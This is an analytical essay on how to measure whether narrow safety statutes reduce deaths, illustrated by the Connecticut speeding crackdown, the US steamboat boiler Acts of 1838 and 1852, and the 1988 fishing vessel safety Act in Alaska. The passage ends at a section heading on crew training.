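# Narrow safety statutes and measured harm reduction: evidence from single-sector rules and its bearing on frontier AI

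## What a narrow safety statute is and how its effect on harm is measured

A narrow safety statute sets specific safety duties for one sector or one hazard. It names the required precautions in advance, whereas a general duty of care requires everyone to take reasonable precautions and leaves courts to decide afterwards what those were. Legislatures have written narrow statutes for steamboats, fishing vessels, cars, airliners and hospital needles, often after a run of deaths, and recently for the companies that train the most capable AI models. It is hard to measure whether a given law reduced deaths, because nobody can observe the same sector in the same years without the law.

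The duties come in three kinds, and American road safety in the 1960s had all of them. An equipment rule requires people to install or carry a specified device. For example, vehicles built for the United States market after 1967 had to have belts that held the upper body as well as the pelvis. An inspection rule requires people to submit to an examination by an official or an approved third party, such as a state's yearly check of every car's condition. A training rule requires people to have specified instruction, practice or experience. Ambulance crews at the time commonly did not have to know first aid, and new federal standards for state programmes set qualifications for them. These examples come from *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a late-1960s address by William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the federal road safety agency.

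### Before, during and after the accident

Haddon's address is better known for another way of sorting safety rules, by when they act. Most people in the field had assumed that safety meant preventing crashes, until they recognized that rules could also save lives by protecting people during a crash. Haddon traced this change to De Haven, a First World War pilot who had survived a serious crash while others died in much milder ones. In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. He inferred that the human body can survive very large impacts if something spreads and cushions the force, and later laboratory work confirmed this.

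Haddon divided the problem into three phases. Before the crash, brakes, truck lighting and driver licensing affect whether it happens. During the crash, belts, door latches, helmets and energy-absorbing steering columns affect who gets hurt and how badly. After the crash, emergency services and fuel tanks that do not spill and burn affect who survives. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a later article, applied the same phases to burns, electrocutions, poisonings and drownings. A single kind of duty can apply in all three phases, since brakes, belts and fuel tanks are all equipment.

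The phase matters for measurement because deaths are a product of several terms:

deaths = exposure × people in accidents per unit of exposure × case fatality rate

Exposure is the amount of risky activity, such as miles driven, flights flown or workers employed. The accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, and the case fatality rate is the share of people caught in an accident who die in it. Better brakes should lower the accident rate. Seat belts and life rafts should lower the case fatality rate without changing the accident rate, so a study that counts only accidents will miss their benefit.

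### What to count

An outcome measure counts the harm itself, such as deaths, injuries or vessels lost, while a compliance measure records whether people followed the rule. Officials often confuse the two, as they did in the speeding crackdown that *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) analyzes. The crackdown was a governor's enforcement campaign and involved no new equipment or training, but its figures illustrate most of the problems that studies of narrow statutes face.

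Two days before Christmas 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced that the state would suspend drivers' licences for thirty days after a first speeding conviction, sixty days after a second, and indefinitely after a third. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, while speeding arrests fell from 4,377 to 2,735. These figures are compliance measures. They show that the state enforced the policy and suggest that drivers slowed down, though Campbell and Ross pointed out that police and prosecutors may have charged some speeders with other offences because the penalty was so heavy. Arrests for driving on a suspended licence also rose, from almost none to about 4 to 6 per cent of all suspensions. The outcome measure was the number of road deaths, which fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956.

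A count of deaths or losses should be compared with a measure of exposure, such as fleet size or miles driven, since a fleet that shrinks by half will lose fewer boats under any law. When deaths rose again in the late summer of 1956, Connecticut's officials pointed out that people had driven 100 million more vehicle miles. But exposure figures can be biased too. Analysts had estimated mileage by multiplying petrol sales by a constant. If a crackdown makes drivers slow down, they burn less petrol per mile, so the mileage estimate comes out too low and the death rate per mile too high, which makes the crackdown look less effective than it was.

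Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved forty lives. He assumed that without it, deaths would have stayed at the previous year's total of 324. An estimate of what would have happened without a policy is called a counterfactual, and the study designs below differ mainly in how they arrive at a better one.

### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

The governor used a before-and-after comparison, which measures the difference between one period before and one period after. It shows that the number changed but rules out almost no explanations for the change. Campbell and Ross listed rival explanations it can't rule out, including other events in the same year (a dry winter, safer new cars), slow trends such as better roads and medical care, changes in record-keeping, and instability in the count.

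An interrupted time series uses many observations on each side of the rule. The analyst fits a trend to the earlier years, extends it past the date of the rule, and treats the extension as the counterfactual. In its simplest form the model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(years since the rule) + εₜ

where Yₜ is the outcome in year t and Dₜ is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The last term before the error is zero until the rule takes effect. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ the sudden jump at the rule, and β₃ the change in slope afterwards. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call this design arguably the "next best" where nobody can randomise.

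An interrupted time series accounts well for a steady trend and shows how a single change compares with the usual variation between years. In the data for 1951 to 1959, Connecticut's fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the previous year's rise, and only trivially larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. However, the toll never rose from one year to the next after the crackdown, as it had before. The design cannot rule out the effect of some other change at about the same date. Neighbouring years also tend to share their errors, so ordinary significance tests detect too many effects. An analyst who sees the data before choosing whether to look for a jump or a change in slope has two chances to find something. Partly for this reason, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, insist that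 the expected form of the effect be fixed beforehand.

A comparison group consists of places or firms that the rule did not cover. The estimated effect is the change in the regulated group minus the change in the comparison group, which removes the effect of anything that hit both alike, such as weather or a recession. This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Traffic deaths per head also fell in all four states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's, with no crackdown. From 1957, though, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling. The most powerful statistical test of the difference, by their colleague Gene Glass, gave a one-tailed significance level between 0.05 and 0.07. A rule can also affect the comparison group.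 Drivers who slow down in Connecticut may keep driving slowly across the state line, and the comparison then understates the effect.

A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off in a rule. Suppose inspectors visit every plant with more than a certain number of injuries per hundred workers. Plants just above and just below that number are nearly alike, and which side they fall on is largely luck, so a sharp difference in their later injuries is good evidence of the visit's effect. This avoids the bias that arises when regulators target the most dangerous plants. The method fails if managers can underreport injuries to stay below the cut-off, or if another duty begins at the same point. It also provides little evidence about plants far from the cut-off, including the most dangerous ones.

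Random assignment is the strongest design because a lottery is unrelated to how dangerous a place was beforehand. Given enough cases, the two groups differ only by the measure and by chance, and statistical tests estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. The usual estimate is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the measure with everyone not assigned, whether or not they received it. Comparing only those who received it would reintroduce self-selection. Legislatures almost never impose a statute by lottery, but an agency with more workplaces than inspectors sometimes chooses which to inspect at random. These lotteries have produced some of the best evidence on inspections. If every workplace in the draw is already under the law, however, the experiment can measure only the effect of an additional inspection and not the effect of the law itself.

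The order is a rough one. A long, quiet series may deserve more trust than a comparison with badly matched neighbours.

### Disasters, reporting and risk-taking

Safety laws tend to follow disasters, and this alone can make a useless law look effective. Suppose deaths in a trade vary by chance around an average of ten a year, and the legislature acts only after a year with sixteen. The expected number for the following year is still ten, so a before-and-after study would, on average, show a fall of more than a third even if the law had no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad periods to be followed by more ordinary ones. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty gives the example of speed cameras, which authorities tend to install after a spate of accidents that would have subsided anyway. It describes an RAC Foundation report that tried to avoid this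 problem by excluding the three years before each camera was installed and using earlier years as the baseline.

Connecticut's record death toll in 1955 very plausibly caused the crackdown, so some fall in 1956 was likely through regression to the mean alone. Regression explains less well why the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours kept widening through 1959. Campbell and Ross still concluded that there was no unequivocal proof that the crackdown had reduced deaths. That seems right, and it suggests giving less weight in such studies to the first year after a disaster than to the years that follow.

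A law can also change how harm is reported, which makes the recorded figures jump when it takes effect. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Türkiye's 2012 workplace safety law, a general statute covering employers across the economy, widened their duty to report injuries, among other changes. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* (Ekimci Deniz, Töreyin and Akgün, 2026) fitted an interrupted time series to national insurance records, in which reported injuries rose from 627 per 100,000 insured employees in 2012 to 2,864 in 2019. The paper attributes this more than fourfold rise to changes in reporting, and there is little reason to doubt that explanation.

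The same records show how a reporting change can distort the case fatality rate, the number of deaths per thousand reported injuries. Between 2007 and 2024 this rate fell by about 80 per cent, from 12.9 to 2.6. Over the same period reported injuries grew ninefold, from 80,602 to 733,646, as employers began to record minor ones, which enlarge the denominator without adding deaths. Deaths rose from 1,043 to 1,897 while the insured workforce doubled, so deaths per 100,000 insured employees fell by only about 9 per cent, from about 12.3 to about 11.2. Deaths are the better outcome measure because they are harder to leave unrecorded than minor injuries, although a switch to a new digital system may have left the 2012 death count too low.

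Compensating behaviour is the extra risk people take because a safety measure protects them, and it can shift harm elsewhere. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman gave the classic statement of the problem in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). Engineers had predicted large benefits from the car standards that followed the federal legislation of 1966, and Haddon cited estimates that the new steering assemblies were cutting drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 per cent. Such estimates describe what happens to people once they are in a crash. Peltzman argued that they overstate what regulation achieves, because a driver who expects to come out of a crash unhurt has less reason to avoid one. He compared the actual death rate with his estimate of the rate without the standards and found no benefit, because there were more accidents, though each was less harmful on average. In the version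 of the argument that Robertson (1977) set out to rebut in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

If a device cuts the case fatality rate by 40 per cent, recklessness would have to raise the number of accidents by two thirds to cancel the benefit (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1). Peltzman's theory predicts some offset but not its size, and later tests on cars, including *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985), found little or none. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it, but he maintains that his critics accept the basic mechanism and dispute only its magnitude. Because behaviour can offset a protective device's benefit, a study of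 the device has to count deaths per unit of exposure and include bystanders. The case fatality rate of the people it protects will improve even if the device saves no lives on balance.

### How many years of data it takes

All of these designs need enough deaths to work with, and a narrow statute by its nature covers a small population. The requirement can be put in a formula. Let a be the average yearly count before the rule, b the average after it, and n the number of years observed on each side. Assume Poisson counts, meaning that events occur independently at a steady rate, in which case the variance of a yearly count equals its mean. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √((a+b)/n). For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level to have 80 per cent power, that is, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall that is real, the fall must be about 1.96 + 0.84 =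 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84(a + b) / (a − b)²

If a trade has ten deaths a year and a rule cuts them to eight, n ≈ 7.84 × 18 / 4, so detecting the drop takes about 35 years of data before the rule and another 35 after it. If the rule halves deaths to five, n ≈ 7.84 × 15 / 25, or about 5 years on each side. *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a published table for field trials, gives similar results. Detecting a one-fifth reduction requires 352.8 expected events in the first group, and detecting a halving requires 47.0. At ten deaths a year, that is 35.3 and 4.7 years.

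If a sector has twice as many deaths a year, detecting the same percentage fall takes half as many years of data. With a hundred deaths a year, about three and a half years of data on each side of the change would be enough to detect the same one-fifth fall. By the same formula, detecting Connecticut's fall from 324 to 284 deaths would take about three years of data on each side, but the governor had only one.

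Even these figures are optimistic, because real counts usually vary more than Poisson counts. Connecticut's death toll rose by more than 80 between 1954 and 1955, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 25. Accidents that kill many people at once also increase the variation, because the deaths in one sinking are not independent. If the variance is three times the mean, the formula gives three times as many years, and over 70 or 200 years a trade will change its technology, workforce and record-keeping several times. Researchers need fewer years of data if they count injuries or near misses, which are far more common, but changes in reporting affect those counts most.

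A study that finds no significant effect may not mean that the rule failed. If a rule prevents two of ten deaths a year, a study with five years of data before and after the rule has only about an 18 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

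## Steamboat boilers: the United States Acts of 1838 and 1852

In 1838 Congress passed the first federal safety law for a private industry in the United States, which dealt with exploding steamboat boilers. In 1852 it passed a much stricter law for passenger boats. Historians usually call the first Act a failure and the second a success. Both Acts addressed the same hazard with very different inspection rules, so comparing them gives a rough test of how a rule's design affects its results.

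Most of the boats ran on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. They used simple high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics. Louis Hunter, in *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949), estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848, though he thought the shock of single disasters moved legislators more than the total did. In 1824 an explosion on the Aetna in New York harbour killed 13 people, and the resulting bill did not pass the House. An explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, and another bill failed in 1832. In April 1838 an explosion on the Moselle killed 151 near Cincinnati, and Congress passed a law within three months. Opponents argued that owners would never neglect safety because they could lose their own boats. A Senate committee replied in an 1840 report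 that owners generally left the running of the boats to agents.

### Why boilers burst

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, unpublished draft) explains that explosions occurred overwhelmingly at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. Crews kept the fires going to save time on departure, so the water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to happen when the boiler was low on water but did not know why. Some people believed water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others thought fresh water flashed into high-pressure steam when it entered an overheated boiler, and others blamed careless crews.

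After the Helen McGregor disaster, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran controlled experiments and blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. They showed that water did not decompose in the boiler, and that injecting water into hot, unsaturated steam lowered the pressure. They also found that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure, so the strength of the metal mattered as well as the conduct of the crew.

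Bache gave Congress a draft bill along with the findings. It set a minimum thickness for boiler plate, limited the metals builders could use, and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure, here to three times the working pressure, to see whether it holds. Congress left almost all of this out of the 1838 Act. In an 1843 Act it was still asking examiners whether hydrostatic pressure was the best test and what limit the law should set. The Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its report. The findings reached a wide public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, included long abstracts in a report printed in 10,000 copies. The 1852 Act finally adopted the hydrostatic test, but at one and a half times the working pressure, half the multiple Bache's bill had required. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and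 "The Democracy"*, found no scientific basis for the reduction and judged the Act technically cruder than French rules in force since 1823.

### The two designs

The table compares the 1838 "Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers" with the 1852 Act that amended it.

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed inspectors | A federal district judge, when an owner or master applied | The customs collector, district judge and supervising inspector chose two for each listed port, with the Treasury Secretary's approval; the President appointed nine supervising inspectors |
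| Who paid them | The owner, $5 per inspection | The Treasury, $200 to $2,000 a year; owners' fees went to the government |
| Boiler check | An opinion every six months on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use" | A yearly hydrostatic test, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers, and checks on iron, valves, gauges and water supply |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a new 42-inch high-pressure boiler of quarter-inch plate; others rated against that standard |
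| Engineers and pilots | Owners had to employ skilled engineers; no licence | Yearly licences, which inspectors could revoke |
| Penalties introduced | $500 for running without a boat licence; up to ten years' hard labour for crew whose negligence killed; an explosion counted as evidence of negligence in lawsuits | Loss of certificate or licence; $200 and up to 18 months' prison for overloading a safety valve; $100 for letting boiler water run low, and possible prison if the boiler then exploded |

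Edmund Burke collected complaints about the first Act from customs officers and others. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, yet one person could certify both. Because boats travelled between districts, owners could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the $5 fee. Criminal penalties did little to make up for weak inspection. Prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, and six of the nine offenders later had their penalties remitted in whole or part. Juries refused to convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. One equipment rule, which required iron rods or chains instead of rope steering lines, made boats so hard to steer that Congress repealed it in 1843.

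The supervising inspectors under the 1852 Act met as a board, wrote rules for the whole country and heard appeals. The Act barred inspectors in one district from overriding repairs ordered in another, which made it harder to seek out a lenient inspector. An inspector who took a private fee lost his office. Enforcement was light at first. Congress let inspectors excuse some boats for ninety days, and in 1853 *Scientific American* complained that most steamboats in its own district still did not comply. But local boards soon began to suspend licences, including those of pilots who had failed to sound bells and whistles in fog before a collision on the Ohio. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed over 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

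### Explosions and deaths

Langlois and colleagues estimated traffic on the western rivers in person-miles, counting passengers and crew, and gave yearly rates of explosions and deaths. The counts below are their rates multiplied by their traffic figures, and cover boiler explosions only.

| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
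|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 2,324 | 53 | 634 | 22.8 | 273 |
| 1839–43 | 3,882 | 39 | 316 | 10.0 | 81 |
| 1844–47 | 4,496 | 43 | 342 | 9.6 | 76 |
| 1848–52 | 8,493 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 12,480 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 8,272 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

A before-and-after comparison favours the Act of 1838, despite its reputation as useless. Explosions per person-mile fell by 56 per cent and deaths per person-mile by 70 per cent. The fall in deaths is weak evidence, because the Moselle explosion alone accounts for nearly a quarter of the earlier deaths and prompted Congress to act. The fall in explosions is stronger evidence, because their rate had been roughly level since 1833, more than halved in 1839 and then stayed near the new level for a decade.

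Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act in a regression covering 1825 to 1860. However, their model fits a single downward trend to the whole period, and a steep trend can hide a real drop. The early part of the trend is also unreliable. The traffic figure printed for 1830, the worst year, repeats the one for 1828, so the rate for 1830 is probably too high. The drop in 1839 may have had other causes, such as better engines, which according to Hunter reached their mature form at about that time. The threat of prison and damages may also have contributed, even though few cases came to court. The evidence that the inspections were worthless is strong, but it comes from testimony about inspectors' conduct, and the explosion counts do not show that the whole Act failed.

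The evidence that the 1852 Act reduced harm is stronger than the evidence for the 1838 Act. Between 1848–52 and 1853–57, explosions per person-mile fell by 71 per cent and deaths by 82 per cent. In a regression that controls for the trend, fleet age and crowding, the 1852 Act is associated with falls of about 65 per cent in explosions and 83 per cent in deaths. Langlois and colleagues also reran the analysis with false dates for the change. The effect was not significant for 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker for 1854 or 1856 than for the true date. A further test, for a change in the regression relationship as a whole after the Act, contains an arithmetic error. The figures in the draft give a statistic of about 3.9, not the printed 5.3, but this still exceeds the 5 per cent threshold of 2.7.

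### How far the counts can be trusted

Contemporaries claimed a larger reduction. A government report of 1857, summarized in the *Baltimore Sun*, gave 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after, a fall of 80 per cent. The earlier figure came from newspapers and the later one from inspectors. Mashaw warns that newspapers almost certainly exaggerated, and in the late 1850s they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If they overcounted to the same degree before 1852, the true fall was about 60 per cent. It was also about 60 per cent if the newspapers were right and the inspectors, whose own work was being judged, missed half the deaths. The series that Langlois and colleagues used reduces this problem by checking explosions against directories of lost and working steamboats that cover both periods.

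Railways cannot explain the 71 per cent fall, because river traffic grew by 38 per cent between 1852 and 1857 and levelled off only in the last years of the decade. The rate is also measured per person-mile, so it allows for changes in traffic. The traffic figures are estimates, but an error large enough to produce the fall seems unlikely.

Better equipment is a more serious rival explanation. In the years just before 1852, boat owners widely adopted the "doctor pump", which kept supplying the boiler with water while the boat was docked. Builders also replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and glass water gauges became practical around 1850. Ownership had also become more concentrated, which gave owners more reason to supervise their engineers. John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described federal regulation as the remedy for an unregulated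 system that had failed. Langlois and colleagues reply that safety had been improving all along, and suggest that federal research may have done more than federal rules. But the rate of explosions per person-mile was higher in 1852 than in 1849, when the research began to circulate widely. Explosions then fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, although traffic rose. New pumps and gauges, spreading boat by boat, would probably have produced a more gradual decline. The Act may have worked partly by forcing the remaining owners to buy this equipment.

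It is harder to tell which part of the 1852 Act reduced the harm. Langlois and colleagues favour the hydrostatic test. Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors and their power over licences, because the technical rules were weaker than the Franklin Institute had advised. The Act's provisions all took effect at about the same time, so the totals do not separate the effects of the test, the inspectors' salaries and the licences. Ferries, tugs and freight boats stayed under the 1838 rules and could have served as a comparison group, but the published series does not count their explosions separately.

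### Whether the protection lasted

Langlois and colleagues projected the pre-1852 relationship forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Applied to the actual traffic, their projection implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, against 47 that occurred. The explosion rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. This may not mean that the Act became less effective, because the gap narrowed mainly through a fall in the projected rate of about an eighth every year, while the actual rate in 1860 was almost the same as in 1853. Between 1839 and 1852 the actual rate had fallen by only about 2 per cent a year. Compared with a continuation of that slower trend, the actual rate in 1860 was about two thirds lower, a gap similar to the one in 1853.

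Deaths per explosion did rise, from 8 in 1853–57 to 19 in 1858–60. Chance may explain much of the increase because there were so few explosions, but boats had also become larger and more crowded, so a single explosion could kill more people.

The extreme case was the Sultana, whose boiler exploded in 1865 on the way from Memphis to St Louis with about 2,300 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. More than 1,500 died, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That is over two and a half times the number killed in all the western explosions of 1853 to 1860. The inspectors, who had certified the boat for 376 passengers, escaped blame, and the operators were held responsible. The 1852 Act forbade overloading, but the penalty was only the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, payable to anyone who sued. A yearly inspection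 could set a safe limit, but compliance depended on the people at the dock on the day of departure.

Congress passed another steamboat safety Act in 1866 and revised the system in 1871. The law as later codified in *Title 52 Steam Vessels* kept the inspections and put a supervising inspector-general over the service. It also required licences for captains and chief mates, as well as for engineers and pilots, who had been licensed since 1852. The series of explosions per person-mile stops in 1860, so we cannot use it to tell whether the Sultana disaster was isolated or part of a wider decline in safety, or whether the 1871 revision saved lives.

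## Fishing vessels: the United States Act of 1988

The Commercial Fishing Industry Vessel Safety Act of 1988 was the first U.S. federal law specifically on fishing boat safety. The steamboat Acts were meant to prevent boiler explosions, whereas the 1988 Act was meant mostly to keep crews alive after their boats sank. It led to equipment and training rules in the early 1990s, and Congress added an inspection rule in 2010. Records from Alaska include how many people were aboard the boats lost each year and how many of them died, so researchers can measure the case fatality rate separately from the number of accidents.

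### Why Congress acted

Reformers had sought federal standards for fishing boats since the 1930s. In 1971 the Coast Guard estimated that a safety programme would prevent 72 per cent of deaths in the industry but concluded that the industry could not afford it. In 1977 the United States pushed foreign fleets out to 200 miles from its coast, and new owners with inexperienced crews rushed to replace them. Between 1981 and 1984 fishing killed an average of 25.8 people a year in Alaska, or 320 per 100,000 workers, compared with 15 per 100,000 in the state's other industries. In 1983 two boats, the Americus and the Altair, were lost with 14 people, and insurers raised premiums.

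This history comes from *The Development and Efficacy of Safety Training for Commercial Fishermen* (Dzugan, 2010). Jerry Dzugan directed the Alaska Marine Safety Education Association (AMSEA), which several agencies set up in 1985 to teach survival skills in fishing ports. The Coast Guard started a voluntary safety programme in 1986, and some owners bought survival gear before the law required it. Their crews did not always know how to use it. According to accident reports, deaths often resulted from simple failures, such as not knowing how to turn on an emergency beacon or having an immersion suit of the wrong size. These voluntary efforts would probably have spread some gear and training without the Act, so a fair counterfactual has to allow for them.

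### Equipment, drills and drill conductors

The Coast Guard phased in the Act's requirements between 1990 and 1995. It first required emergency radio beacons, which transmit a boat's position to rescuers, and immersion suits, which keep a person afloat and warm in cold water. It then required life rafts on boats registered with the Coast Guard, and later on the generally smaller boats registered with the states. Crews also had to include people trained in first aid and resuscitation.

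Lincoln and Conway (1999), in *Preventing commercial fishing deaths in Alaska*, sorted the requirements by Haddon's three phases (before, during and after an accident) and found most of them in the last two. A few could help prevent a sinking, including compasses, anchors, bilge pumps, high-water alarms and fire extinguishers. But the Act did not set standards for hull stability or strength, and skippers did not need a licence.

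The training rule followed another accident, in March 1990, when the trawler Aleutian Enterprise capsized and nine people died. The Coast Guard then used its powers under the Act to require monthly drills, in which the whole crew practises what to do about a fire, flooding, a person overboard or an order to abandon ship. A drill conductor, who has taken a formal course in running the drills, must lead them. The Coast Guard gave the industry from September 1991 to September 1994 to train enough conductors.

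According to Dzugan, the rule had two flaws. First, the conductor did not have to belong to the crew or even be aboard, so officers who boarded a boat at sea could not easily check compliance, and the crew might face an emergency without its best-trained person. Second, the south-eastern and south-western states had few or no courses, and the Coast Guard was reluctant to enforce a duty that people there had no practical way to meet.

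### Alaska from 1991 to 1998

Lincoln and Conway worked for the federal institute for occupational safety, NIOSH, which began a full count of Alaskan fishing deaths in 1991. They combined that count with Coast Guard records of lost boats.

| Year | All fishing deaths | Deaths in sinkings | People aboard lost boats | Case fatality rate | Boats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 36 | 25 | 93 | 27% | 39 |
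| 1992 | 35 | 26 | 113 | 23% | 44 |
| 1993 | 22 | 14 | 83 | 17% | 24 |
| 1994 | 11 | 4 | 131 | 3% | 36 |
| 1995 | 18 | 11 | 106 | 10% | 26 |
| 1996 | 24 | 13 | 114 | 11% | 39 |
| 1997 | 4 | 1 | 84 | 1% | 31 |
| 1998 | 13 | 9 | 124 | 7% | 37 |

Boats kept sinking at about the same pace, around 35 a year with about 106 people aboard in total, but far fewer of those people died. At the 1991 rate of 25 deaths per 93 people, the sinkings of 1998 would have killed about 33 of the 124 people aboard (124 × 25/93). Nine died, about 24 fewer. This estimate depends heavily on the starting year. At the 1993 rate, 21 people would have died, which reduces the difference to 12.

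Lincoln and Conway tested the fall in the case fatality rate for a linear trend and obtained a chi-squared statistic of 33.3, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The test assumes that deaths in the same sinking are independent, which they are not. Because the average lost boat carried about three people, the corrected statistic may be only a third or a quarter as large. Even a quarter would be about 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

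Most of the fall in the death rate came between 1993 and 1994, although the test for a linear trend might suggest a steady decline. In 1991–93, 22 per cent of those aboard died, compared with about 7 per cent in 1994–98. The drop came several years after the first equipment rules and around the deadline for training drill conductors. The Act took effect in stages, unlike the steamboat Act of 1852, so in principle each stage's effect could be measured. But the stages came too close together to separate the effects of suits, rafts, beacons and training, and one sinking with a large crew can move a year's figure by several percentage points.

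Some direct evidence suggests that the gear helped. Lincoln and Conway had records of whether 93 people wore a flotation device in sinkings that killed at least one person. Of the 46 who wore one, 32 survived (70 per cent), compared with 11 of the 47 who did not (23 per cent). Lincoln and Conway report that survivors were 7.5 times more likely to have worn one (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 21.1), but that figure is an odds ratio, and wearers were about three times as likely to survive. Part of the difference may come from the accidents themselves, since people who have time to put on a suit also have time to launch a raft and call for help. The records were also missing for about half of those who died.

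### Other explanations for the fall

The main weakness of the Alaskan series is that it begins in 1991, after the first requirements took effect in 1990, so it has no case fatality rate from before the Act. It therefore cannot show whether survival was already improving through the 1980s as owners bought gear voluntarily.

The first two years were also bad, with 36 and 35 deaths, so some later improvement was likely through regression to the mean. Lincoln and Conway warned that deaths on crab boats could return to their historical average. For all fishing deaths in Alaska, their article and Dzugan's give figures of "more than 20", 25.8 and 31 a year for slightly different periods in the 1980s. The 1994–98 average of 14 is lower than any of these. The bad start therefore explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

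Survival suits and life rafts should have had little effect on deaths that did not involve a lost boat, so those deaths provide another check. Calculated as all fishing deaths minus deaths in sinkings, they fell by about a third, from about nine a year in 1991–93 to six a year in 1994–98, while deaths in sinkings fell by about two thirds. Something besides survival gear was evidently reducing deaths too, perhaps less time at sea. Less time at sea would reduce the number of deaths but not the share of people who die once their boat has sunk.

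Changes in the fisheries could affect that share by changing where and when boats sank. In 1994 the state closed its largest and historically most dangerous red king crab fishery because stocks were low, and the weight of crab processed was 51 per cent lower than in 1992. Crab boats work far offshore in winter, and people who abandon them are less likely to survive. The closure may explain why the share was as low as 3 per cent in 1994, but it does not explain the 1 per cent in 1997, when there was no similar closure. Lincoln and Conway also found that most of the fall since 1991 came from boats in other fisheries.

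The change in halibut fishing was more lasting. Until 1995 the authorities opened the halibut fishery for 24 hours at a time, on dates fixed months ahead. Boats had to go out whatever the weather or miss the chance to fish. In 1995 each boat received its own quota and eight months to catch it. From 1991 to 1994, eleven people died in six halibut fishing accidents, all in heavy seas. Nobody died in that fishery from 1995 to 1998.

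Later research supports the idea that quotas make people more cautious. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied the West Coast sablefish fishery, which had a nine-day season in 1994 and moved to individual shares and a seven-month season in 2001. They matched fishing records with wind data from the National Weather Service. Fishing on the windiest days fell by 79 per cent after the change, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered*. Pfeiffer and Gratz expected deaths and sinkings to fall as well, but they measured only risk-taking. Still, a drop that large shows that a rule written to manage fish can change behaviour that survival suits don't affect.

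Quotas are a weaker explanation for what happened in Alaska up to 1998. Deaths in the halibut fishery averaged fewer than three a year, while annual deaths in all sinkings fell by about 14 between 1991–93 and 1994–98. The biggest drop in the case fatality rate came in 1994, a year before the halibut quotas began. If quotas had kept boats in port during storms, fewer should have sunk, but the number lost hardly changed. Quotas could still have helped by moving some sinkings into calmer water, where more people survive.

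The fall in the case fatality rate was probably real, and survival gear is the most likely main cause. The size of the fall is less certain. The drop from 27 to 7 per cent, or about three quarters, starts from the worst year. Comparing 1993 with 1995–98, which leaves out both that year and the crab closure, gives a fall from 17 to 8 per cent, or about half. Lincoln and Conway report a similar pattern in Canada, where non-fatal injuries continued at about the same rate but deaths generally fell after the country introduced training, inspection and other safety standards in the 1980s.

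There is also little sign that crews compensated by taking more risks. If their suits had made them feel safe enough to take much greater risks, more boats should have sunk. The comparison is imperfect because there is no yearly count of days at sea, so sinkings per day at sea could have risen even if the total stayed constant.

### Whether trained crews were more likely to survive

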